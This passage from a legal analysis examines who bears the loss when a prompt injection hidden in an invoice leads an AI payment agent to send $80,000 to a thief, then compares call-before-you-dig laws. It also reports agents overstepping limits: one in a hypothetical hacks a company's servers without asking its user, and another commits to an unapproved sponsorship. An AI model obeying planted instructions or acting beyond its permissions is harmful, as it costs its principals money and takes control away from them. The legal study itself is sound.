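In the invented example, the filter stops 60 percent of the expected loss, which is just enough to show that leaving it out caused the harm if the owner has no better evidence. Approval that catches half of what remains falls just short, and approval that catches 13.6 percent falls far short. A firm can therefore be careless for leaving out a cheap check and never have to pay for it, because the check would have failed in most individual cases. Leaving out several checks makes the firm's position worse. The filter and payment approval together would have stopped 80 percent of the expected loss, so the owner should complain about both omissions.

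These averages matter less if better evidence exists. An expert could run the actual invoice through filters sold at the time and see which ones catch it. Causation is easier to prove when the missing check is a fixed rule or a permission limit. The $5,000 daily cap, for instance, would have stopped most of the money from leaving that day.

### "A criminal took the money"

Each defendant will point out that the thief caused the loss deliberately. A crime can break the chain of causation between carelessness and harm, but it usually doesn't if the risk of that crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar. The only reason to screen invoices for hidden instructions is to stop people who put them there, so the manager has little to gain from this defence.

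Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took a similar view of a data breach in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals had stolen personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of the details to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had kept the information on internet-connected computers without adequate encryption, firewalls or authentication. The court held that UPMC had a duty to its employees to store their information with reasonable care, and that the thieves' crime did not remove that duty because UPMC's own conduct had created the opportunity for it.

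That ruling let the case continue without deciding whether UPMC had been careless. Most data-breach suits end in dismissal or settlement, so courts have said far more about who owes a duty than about how much security is enough. These cases are good precedents for the manager's duty, but a jury couldn't use them to decide whether a filter that misses 40 percent of attacks is adequate.

The developer has a stronger argument that the thief's crime should relieve it of liability. As Ramakrishnan points out, courts are reluctant to hold sellers of ordinary products responsible for what bad customers do with them. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that a buyer has a licence. But the thief exploited a weakness in a product that someone else was using as intended. The thief was not the developer's customer and didn't need the model for anything, so the product is more like a defective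 lock than a car sold to a reckless driver.

### "The owner lost only money"

The economic loss rule is the most serious obstacle to suing the vendor or the developer. Under this rule, a person usually can't recover in negligence for a financial loss unless it results from injury to them or damage to their property. One reason is that financial harm spreads easily. If a careless driver blocks a bridge, every shop beyond it may lose a day's sales, and courts don't want the driver to owe money to all of them. The owner might argue that theft of money is a loss of property, but Ramakrishnan notes that the rule might complicate recovery even when a hacker takes a customer's funds from a bank.

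The rule gives the manager little protection, because the manager had a contract with the owner and was holding the owner's money. Some states would make the owner sue for breach of contract instead of negligence, but a promise to manage a property carefully probably requires much the same precautions. In *Dittman*, the court allowed a negligence claim for purely financial loss because UPMC's duty to its employees existed independently of any contract.

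On the vendor's liability, courts could look to two cases in which banks sued over stolen card numbers. In one, hackers stole data on about 2.4 million cards from the grocery chain Schnucks, and the banks that issued the cards sued the chain for the cost of replacing them and covering fraud. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 2018, reasoning that the card networks' contracts already divided such losses among the participants. A vendor could similarly argue that the owner should sue the manager and the manager should sue the vendor, because those are the parties they have contracts with.

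In 2013, a different federal appeals court let a similar claim proceed against the payment processor Heartland. Applying New Jersey law, it found that the banks were an identifiable group whose losses Heartland could have foreseen, and that they might otherwise have no remedy. A vendor that sells payment agents to property managers seems to be in a similar position, because it knows that building owners will lose money if its product fails. The developer of a general-purpose model can't identify the potential victims nearly as well.

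The obstacle may be smaller for other kinds of harm. If the agent had emailed the tenants' Social Security numbers to a stranger, the claim against the manager would closely resemble *Dittman*. If it had shut off the heating and burst the pipes, the owner would have ordinary property damage, and the rule would not bar a suit against the vendor.

### The answer in England

English courts haven't decided much about AI harms either, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, has predicted how they will rule. In July 2026 it published a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

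The taskforce concluded that existing law can handle AI without a new liability regime. It expects contracts to divide most losses and negligence law to cover most of the rest. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a professional who exercises no oversight over an AI system's output is likely to be negligent, as is one who adopts a new system without checking that it suits the task. The developer of a narrow application may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee.

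The taskforce treated two situations differently, and prompt injection falls under both. It compared a developer whose AI a criminal misuses to a knife maker, who isn't normally liable for stabbings. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce would make exceptions where the AI was obviously dangerous or where the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. By contrast, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable when an AI causes harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

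The agent that paid the thief was acting autonomously, and a criminal was also misusing it. The manager should probably lose whether a court treats the case as autonomous action or as misuse, because it could have required approval and the risk was well known. The developer's liability could depend on which view the court takes. A&O Shearman doubts the knife comparison because misused AI can do far more widespread harm. The comparison also fits prompt injection badly, since a knife maker's customer chooses to stab someone, whereas the agent's owner and user both wanted it to do something harmless.

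The taskforce was fairly generous to claimants on proof. If a firm failed to keep records that would have shown what its agent did, a court could draw inferences in the claimant's favour. Experts could also rerun events with different safeguards. Mishcon de Reya reports that, where several careless parties each contributed to one harm, the taskforce saw no reason in principle why a claimant couldn't succeed by proving that a defendant's carelessness materially contributed to it, without proving that the harm would otherwise not have happened.

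English law also generally limits recovery for purely financial loss to cases in which the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. The manager took on that responsibility, but the vendor probably didn't. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was much more pessimistic than the taskforce. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports the institute's finding that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants. Both could be partly right, because judges may be able to fit these cases into existing law while many victims still have no defendant they can afford to sue.

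### Should negligence be the main rule?

Most scholars who have written about AI liability want something stricter than negligence. But Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers, arguing that general-purpose models need a broad duty. For example, a duty of reasonable care can cover a company that uses a dangerous model internally or lets someone steal one, while product liability may not.

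Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for harms even though they don't get paid for some of the benefits they create. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a reason to make the model less helpful to everyone. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the help was unjustified. Other scholars, including Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, would keep strict liability and use subsidies to reward the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reasons for blocking a particular kind of answer, and that governments are unlikely to manage subsidies detailed enough to do so.

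This argument is weaker for prompt injection than for the programming tutor, because the tutor's skill also helps honest students, while no honest user benefits when an agent follows a thief's instructions in an invoice. The argument still applies somewhat, because a developer facing strict liability might make its agents refuse so many ordinary invoices that the agents become useless.

Ramakrishnan admits that present negligence law has gaps. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim, because the developer had no duty to prevent purely financial loss. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. That may not help the building's owner. A bookkeeper who paid a forged invoice in good faith would normally have committed no crime, so the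 new duty might not cover an agent that was deceived in the same way. His alternative fits the owner's case better. It would require care against financial harm from a model that behaves contrary to clear expectations of safety, and people surely expect a payment agent not to take orders from strangers.

He would also make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer it from a clear malfunction alone. He reasons that a bad malfunction usually means the developer either missed a serious risk or knew about it and released the model anyway. The inference is weaker for prompt injection. Even the most resistant model in the public competition followed 0.5 percent of attacks, so a single attack could succeed against a developer who had taken every known precaution.

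Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough. A company that might have to hand over its safety research in a lawsuit has a reason not to do the research. He concludes that governments urgently need to regulate developers before harm occurs.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. In the invented example, a firm that buys the filter and approves its payments has done what the Hand formula requires, but an expected loss of $16,000 a year remains. If the thief still gets through, the building's owner bears the loss under negligence law.

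## Who bears the loss under the law as it stands?

The building's owner can probably recover the $80,000 from the property manager, if the manager has the money. The manager will have trouble recovering it from the agent vendor, because software contracts usually limit what a vendor must pay. The developer is unlikely to pay anything, and nobody can find the thief. The loss therefore tends to stay with the firm that deployed the agent, or with its client if that firm can't pay.

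### From the owner to the manager

The owner's claim against the manager is the easiest in the chain because the two have a contract. The contract lets the manager spend the owner's money on certain things, which do not include payments to a thief. The owner might therefore win without proving that the manager was careless, though evidence of carelessness would help.

The same contract may protect the manager. Property management agreements often excuse the manager's mistakes, or make the owner cover claims against the manager, unless the manager was grossly negligent. Gross negligence is a serious departure from ordinary care. Letting software pay out a client's money without approval might count as gross negligence, since several governments had warned against it, but the owner would have to persuade a court. American judges tend to read clauses that protect the manager narrowly, especially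 if the wording doesn't mention negligence.

A judgment against the manager also recovers only what the manager can pay, and a small firm that looks after other people's buildings may own very little. The owner or the manager could also try to recover the loss from the bank, whose liability depends on separate rules about payment security.

### Whose act was the payment?

The manager might want to argue that the agent, not the firm, made the payment. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about fares for travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow retroactive claims. It told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity,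 responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the decision doesn't bind American courts and came from a simple consumer dispute. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's, and it held the airline liable for not taking reasonable care to make them accurate, rather than merely because the chatbot was wrong.

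American law on electronic contracts attributes an agent's acts in a similar way. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if a program made it and no person reviewed it. Baker McKenzie notes that the program's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which leaves courts to decide when it is. Forty-nine states have adopted a similar uniform law. The legal blogger profhoffman (2026) reads these state laws more broadly, as treating anything an agent does as its deployer's act.

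Ordinary agency law would often lead to the same result. A principal, the person for whom an agent acts, is bound by what the agent had permission to do, and also by what the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had permission to do. Suppose the hidden instructions had made the software order $80,000 of roofing from an honest contractor. The contractor could argue that the firm presented the software as able to place orders, and the firm would probably owe the price. A contractor who had planted the instructions could not claim to have reasonably relied on the order.

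It is harder to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs deal with each other. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), examines *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange wanted to undo the trades as an obvious mistake. Singapore's highest court held them binding because the trader's programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program. One judge dissented and would have asked whether any reasonable trader could have thought the price genuine. The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is difficult to apply to an AI agent, whose programmer may never have considered anything like the disputed deal.

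American courts have begun to hear cases about AI products that act or converse on their own, but their early rulings leave most of these questions open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let several claims proceed over a chatbot linked to a 14-year-old's death, without deciding whether a chatbot can intend anything. In another case, an online marketplace sued the developer of an agent that shopped on its site through customers' accounts. According to Baker McKenzie, the trial court doubted that a customer's permission was enough to authorize the agent's access, but the court's order against the agent is on hold during an appeal.

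### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026 and stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, which covers the developer, the vendor and the manager. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted.

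The bill was a precaution, because no one had yet tested the autonomy defence in court, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers. Companies facing claims over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The final text addresses most of that objection by expressly allowing defendants to make their other arguments.

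The California law changes little in the property manager's case, because the manager had better defences than the agent's autonomy. The manager could still argue that a criminal tricked the agent or that the vendor sold a weak product. The ban matters more when an agent goes wrong without an attacker, as Summer Yue's did when it deleted messages. Even then, a defendant could accept responsibility for the agent in general but argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular behaviour. Courts will have to decide when that argument is really about foreseeability and when it is the banned defence reworded.

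### From the manager to the vendor

If the manager repays the owner and then tries to recover the money from the vendor, the software contract will commonly limit the claim in several ways. The vendor disclaims any warranty, or promise, that the product is free of errors and security flaws. It also excludes indirect losses, and its lawyers would argue that the manager's repayment to a client is one. It caps any remaining liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the past year. The customer may also have to indemnify the vendor, which means covering the vendor's costs if someone else sues over the customer's use of the product.

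If the manager pays $6,000 a year for the agent, a cap of one year's fees would leave the manager with at least $74,000 of the loss. The indemnity could cost the manager more, because if the owner sued the vendor directly and won, the vendor could try to recover the damages from the manager.

The cap binds only the parties who agreed to it. The owner did not, so the owner could recover all $80,000 with a valid claim against the vendor. The economic loss rule usually blocks that claim, which also stops outsiders from getting around the cap.

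Some companies already make their customers bear the risk of AI agents. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Singapore paper includes an invented contract that makes users responsible for an agent that "may sometimes take unexpected actions". Its contributors worried that if every company in the chain used such a disclaimer, all the risk would fall on the user, who often understands it least.

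American courts usually enforce these terms between businesses, even if the smaller one could not negotiate. They make exceptions for fraud and deliberate harm, and in many states for gross negligence. English and Singaporean courts have more power to intervene because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets them refuse to enforce some unreasonable exclusions.

The manager might try agency law instead. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that courts could treat the customer as principal and the software vendor as the customer's legal agent. The vendor would then be liable for exceeding its authority, unless the customer later approved the transaction. Vendors can deny such a relationship in their terms, but courts consider how the parties dealt with each other as well as what the terms call the relationship.

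A federal judge in California accepted a related idea in *Mobley v. Workday* in 2024. The judge let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screened applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. The discrimination laws in that case expressly cover agents, so the ruling helps the property manager only a little.

### The developer and the thief

The vendor's contract with the developer probably has similar limits, so the developer usually doesn't bear the loss. The manager and the owner may have no contract with the developer.

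Under product liability, an injured person can sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, to which product liability doesn't apply. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) finds that courts are moving away from this view and now examine how companies design AI systems, with *Garcia* as the main example. The change is important for people who suffer physical injury, but it doesn't help the owner much, because American product liability generally excludes purely financial loss too.

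The thief owes the full amount. The owner can also claim the stolen money itself, or what the thief bought with it, from anyone who didn't acquire it honestly and for value. This right is most useful in the first hours, while the money is still in an account that a bank or court can freeze.

### Dividing the loss among several defendants

If several parties are at fault, the jury in most American states assigns each one a percentage of the fault. States differ on how much the owner can then collect from each defendant. Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full damages from any one liable defendant, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and the owner goes without the share of anyone who can't pay.

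This difference is expensive because the thief shares the fault. Suppose a jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the thief, 30 percent to the manager and 20 percent to the vendor, and the owner has a valid claim against all three.

| Rule | Manager pays | Vendor pays | Owner is left without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Up to $80,000 | The rest | Nothing |
| Several liability, ignoring the thief | $48,000 | $32,000 | Nothing |
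| Several liability, counting the thief | $24,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 |

States disagree about whether a careless defendant can reduce its share of the damages by assigning some of the blame to a criminal. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, recommends that a defendant who failed to guard against a specific crime also be liable for the criminal's share. That rule seems right for prompt injection, since the missing check was meant to stop the thief.

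California keeps joint liability for financial losses, so a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could collect all medical bills and lost wages from the software company even if the car's maker was also at fault. The legislative analysis of AB 316 misleadingly suggests that the pedestrian would recover less from the software company, but the case it cites, *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), reduces damages for the plaintiff's own fault. Likewise, the building's owner would lose part of the claim only if the owner had also been careless, for example by telling the manager to skip payment approvals to save on fees.

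### The European Union

The European Union has made it easier to sue software makers, but not for a loss like this one. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered.

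The manufacturer is liable, and ActuIA notes that "manufacturer" includes a company that sells an agent under its own brand. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so a claimant could sue both the vendor and the developer of the model inside the agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. A property manager that only uses the agent is not liable under the directive.

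The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, according to EUbusiness, the court may ask the claimant to show only that a defect, or its causal role, was likely. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption. These rules would help claimants in a prompt injection case, where only the vendor and the developer may have the records needed to explain what the model did.

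A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, exploits a defect in the product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) adds that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide security updates while it still controls the software. A manufacturer also can't use its contract terms to exclude liability to the injured person.

The owner can't recover the $80,000 under the directive, which excludes purely financial loss, and has to rely on national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but it excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also compensates only natural persons, so a company that owned the building couldn't claim at all. If the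 same hidden instructions had made an agent shut off the heating, and a burst pipe had ruined a tenant's furniture, the tenant could claim.

Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Januschewsky found that Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a country has implemented it, so Austrian claimants may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

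The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped the owner by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. It would have applied to any kind of loss that national law compensates, which in some countries includes purely financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the Parliament was split over bringing such rules back.

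The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and mostly leaves compensation to other laws. Deployers of "high-risk" systems will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the system and keep its logs. A claimant could use a breach of these duties as evidence of carelessness. But *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. These systems fall into eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. Paying contractors' invoices isn't among them, so the manager probably won't have these duties even after the rules take effect.

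### Where Singapore's experts agreed and disagreed

IMDA's paper records discussions held between March and May 2026 among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company employees. They included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could have to pay more under stricter rules, though participants did not speak for their employers. The paper makes no policy recommendations.

Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. The group agreed that an AI agent can't itself be legally responsible. It generally thought that a company falls short of reasonable care if it provides too few safeguards in the part of the system it controls. It expected victims to find it very hard in practice to prove what went wrong, because so many companies contribute to one agent. An outsider generally can't enforce the contracts between those companies.

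Much of the disagreement came out in a hypothetical case. Alice tells a personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask before doing anything sensitive. The agent needs Alice's details from a file, but the company that stores the file is offline for maintenance. The agent hacks into the company's servers, causing an outage and exposing other customers' documents. It writes in its reasoning that it would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

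Members disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen this. Some thought existing law could deal with many surprising acts by agents, because a defendant needs to foresee only the type of harm, such as financial loss. Some went further and argued that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so those who build and use them accept the risk. The paper still treats foreseeability as a likely obstacle, because hacking a server is very different from booking a class. The diverted invoice is an easier case, because theft is the obvious danger of letting software pay bills from strangers.

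They also differed over how much to expect of developers. Some thought a developer can only guard against general risks, because it doesn't know how customers will use its model. Others thought developers should do more, because they have the most control over the model. Members also disagreed about proof. Some saw no problems that courts hadn't handled before, while others thought AI made proof much harder than earlier technology had. A claimant might have to examine a model's training data as well as its code, and there is no agreed standard for how much data is enough.

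They also disagreed about strict liability. Supporters liked that victims wouldn't have to work out which company was at fault. Opponents feared unlimited liability, and objected that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would be treated like one that hadn't. Supporters replied that the careful company had also released an agent it knew was unpredictable. Possible compromises included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, capping the amount owed, or keeping a negligence standard but shifting the burden of proof.

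### Three proposals from scholars

Scholars have suggested several ways to close the gaps in this chain. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts start from the interaction log, a time-stamped record of what the user asked, what the agent did and what anyone approved. The court would look at the harmful step and ask whether:

- a person had set an overall goal;
- the log connects that goal to the step;
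- the step was within the agent's permissions;
- the step was high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected a third party, and went ahead without confirmation.

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't afford that and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship served Heyneman's goal, but Heyneman had never approved it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client chooses the result and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would shift towards the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or confirmation. If an agent abandoned the user's goal altogether, Yao would hold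 the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

For the diverted invoice, the log would show a goal of paying bills, a payment that looked connected to it, permission to pay, and no confirmation, so the missing confirmation would be the central fault under Yao's method. The vendor would bear more of the blame if it hadn't offered a confirmation step, and the manager would bear more if it had knowingly switched that step off. This divides fault sensibly between the two, but the comparison with contractors wouldn't protect the manager from the owner, because a firm that hires an outside bookkeeper still has to account for its client's money. Yao's examples involve no attacker, so they don't settle how to treat a thief's instructions in the log.

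The company most likely to be sued often controls the agent's log. Yao proposes letting courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or inadequate, or making the company prove that it wasn't at fault.

Gervais and Nay are more concerned that everyone will blame the software. They call an AI system a "phantom agent" because it acts in practice but isn't a legal person. They would continue to deny it legal personhood and attribute its conduct to the people and companies behind it. A court would decide when to treat that conduct as intentional by considering how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how sensitive the setting was.

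Gervais and Nay support their argument with two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a piece of software while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated licence negotiations, agents made up budget limits and other constraints that weren't in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that a firm that gives an agent broad discretion should bear the risk of how the agent uses it, as it would with an employee.

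This works well against a defendant who blames the machine, but deciding that the payment was the manager's act doesn't make it wrongful. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, and a bookkeeper who reasonably trusted a convincing invoice may not have committed one. Whether the agent acted intentionally also doesn't matter when a thief deceived it. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each company controlled, but they give no method for calculating each company's share.

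Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, focuses on the influence of developers, including companies that design and sell agents. Agency law assumes that an agent works for a principal who directs it. An AI agent supposedly works for its user, but its developer keeps shaping what it does in ways the user can't see. Lee calls such developers shadow principals, a term Stocker and Lehr (2025) had also used in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that favours shops which share revenue with its developer.

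Lee would adapt the duties that agents already owe their principals, such as loyalty, to account for these companies. Suppose the vendor had set its agent to pay invoices without asking, because customers disliked interruptions, and never told the manager. A duty of loyalty might give the manager a claim that didn't depend on the contract's warranties, though the vendor would surely try to disclaim that duty too. The owner would benefit directly only if the duty also protected third parties.

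Others doubt that the law of human agents is the best solution. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, agree that an agent should do what its principal wants and no more, but look to computer science for much of the solution. According to The Regulatory Review, they want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes. An explanation that named the account about to receive $80,000 might have helped the manager more than a claim against the vendor afterwards.

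## How do call-before-you-dig laws work, and have they reduced damage?

One-call laws require anyone who plans to dig to notify a central service, so that the owners of buried pipes and cables can mark them before digging starts. These laws set out the precautions in advance, whereas negligence law leaves a court to decide after an accident which precautions someone should have taken. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2014), found in a study for Congress that every American state had a law requiring notice before digging, but there was no national one.

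Suppose the property manager hires a contractor to replace a drain behind a building in New Jersey. The contractor must follow the New Jersey Legislature's *Underground Facility Protection Act* (1994), which gives the owners of buried lines, mostly utilities, nearly as much to do as the contractor.

### From the call to the trench

The contractor must contact the state's one-call centre three to ten business days before digging. The contractor describes the site, the work, the approximate depth and the starting time, and names the person it is working for. If the location is still unclear, it first marks the edge of the area in white.

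The centre gives the contractor a confirmation number, names the utilities it will alert and passes the details on to them. It must keep the record of the request, known as a ticket, for seven years, so either side can later prove whether the contractor called. A building or excavation permit doesn't take effect until the contractor shows proof of the call. According to the Common Ground Alliance's *2023 DIRT Report* (2024), American centres received about 42 million requests in 2023 and sent roughly six notices for each. The Alliance is an industry association that collects damage reports from utilities, excavators and others.

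Each utility has three business days to mark its lines, and the marks must be within 18 inches of the pipe or cable. Yellow stands for gas and oil, red for electricity, orange for telephone and cable television, blue for water and green for sewers. Locators, the people who place the marks, use the utility's records or detection equipment. They don't dig, so the marks are approximate.

If there are no marks, the contractor can't tell whether the ground is clear or the locator never came. New Jersey therefore requires a utility with no lines at the site to make a reasonable effort to tell the contractor. Some states require a "positive response", in which every utility confirms that it has marked its lines or has none there. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *2024 Damage Prevention Report Card* found only one state whose rules come close to also requiring utilities to share maps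 and photographs.

Once the marks are down, the contractor must dig by hand to find a marked line before using machinery within two feet of it. It has to protect the marks while it works, and it needs a new ticket after 45 business days. If it damages a line, it must tell the utility immediately, even if it has only scraped the coating. Pennsylvania also requires a call to 911 if flammable, toxic or corrosive material escapes.

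New Jersey exempts emergency work, provided someone notifies the centre as soon as reasonably possible. It also exempts routine garden work with hand tools, and farmers who till no deeper than 18 inches. Some states have exempted whole groups of excavators, such as property owners or local governments.

A contractor's call does little good if the gas pipe's owner never hears about it. New Jersey requires utilities to join the system and pay for it, but its regulator can exempt a utility whose lines pose no danger to the public or can't be hit. PHMSA found that some states left membership voluntary. In those states, excavators have to work out which non-member utilities may have lines nearby and contact them separately.

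### What skipping the call does to a lawsuit

If a contractor in New Jersey doesn't call before digging and breaks a gas pipe, the failure to call is "prima facie evidence in any civil or administrative proceeding" that the contractor's negligence caused the damage. This means it is enough to prove the point unless the contractor rebuts it.

This helps the gas company with causation as well as carelessness. Under ordinary negligence per se, the company would still have to prove that a call would have prevented the accident. In New Jersey, the contractor has to show that a call would not have prevented it. The contractor might do this with evidence that the pipe was missing from the company's maps and that a locator would have missed it too.

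West Virginia is harsher on the excavator but protects fewer people. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Duties and responsibilities of excavators*, an excavator that breaks the rules and damages a line owes the utility the "total cost to repair the damage", even if the utility doesn't prove negligence. The rule applies only if the utility belongs to the one-call system and, when it received proper notice, generally met its own duties. Ordinary law governs harm to anyone else.

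That leaves out most of the loss. Water Online's *New Report* (2026) gives the Common Ground Alliance's estimate that damage to buried lines cost the American economy $83.2 billion in 2025, and repairs were only 5.9 percent of that. The estimate assumes a high level of damage and includes costs that are hard to measure, such as disruption to communities. But even if the other costs were only a third of the Alliance's figure, repairs would make up about 16 percent of the total. A restaurant that closed for a week because it had no gas would have to sue the contractor for negligence, and the economic loss rule would probably defeat the claim.

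Pennsylvania's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, protects an excavator that hits a line from liability to the utility or anyone else harmed, as long as the excavator followed the act and "was not otherwise negligent". A contractor that called and waited but then dug carelessly can still be liable.

If the excavator and the utility were both at fault, Pennsylvania law reduces what the utility can recover. For example, if the repair costs $20,000 and the utility's inaccurate marks contributed 40 percent of the damage, a contractor who dug carelessly near the marks would owe $12,000.

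Excavators and utilities that break the rules can also face fines. New Jersey's ordinary civil penalties run from $1,000 to $2,500 a day, but can reach $200,000 a day for violations involving gas or hazardous-liquid pipelines. Knowingly digging without first using the one-call system is a criminal offence there.

### When the contractor called but the marks were wrong

In New Jersey, a utility that fails to mark its lines properly must pay the costs of an excavator that damages them, including labour, equipment and idle time. If a contractor hit a gas pipe that the gas company had marked ten feet from its actual position, the company would owe the contractor for the lost day's work. An excavator that damages a line while violating the state's call-before-you-dig law owes the utility the same kinds of costs. Disputes over less than $25,000 go through an alternative to court, such as mediation.

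In Pennsylvania, if a utility doesn't respond to a timely request to mark its lines, the excavator may generally start on the planned date, as long as it takes care. If the excavator arrives and finds a line unmarked or wrongly marked, it must notify the centre again and keep out of the affected area. If the utility still hasn't provided enough information after three hours, the excavator may go ahead carefully. The project's owner must pay for the extra careful digging, even if the contract assigns that cost to the excavator.

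The excavator may still be unable to recover the cost of delays from the utility. In *Excavation Technologies v. Columbia Gas* (2009), a contractor asked a gas company to mark its lines. The contractor alleged that the company marked some wrongly and missed others, and that hitting them delayed its work. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the contractor had suffered only financial loss. The state's one-call act gave it no right to recover that loss from the company, and the court declined to create one. The contractor would have had a much better claim under New Jersey's statute, which expressly covers downtime.

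### From a local service to a national number

Utilities began sharing notices before states required them to. *An Examination of Outside Forces Damage to Natural Gas Pipelines* (Zebe, 1987), a study for the US Department of Transportation, traces the first one-call system to Rochester, New York, in 1964. Pennsylvania passed its law in 1974. Connecticut passed a law establishing a mandatory statewide system in 1977, according to the state's *Call Before You Dig History*. By 1985, 31 states and the District of Columbia had laws to promote safe digging.

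Callers still needed to know the right centre's number until 2007, when PHMSA, the industry and the Federal Communications Commission set up 811, a free number that connects callers anywhere in the country to the centre for their area. The number made it easier to comply but left each state's rules in place. A fall in damage after 2007 would therefore be stronger evidence for the effect of the number and its advertising than for the effect of the legal duty to call, which many states had imposed decades earlier.

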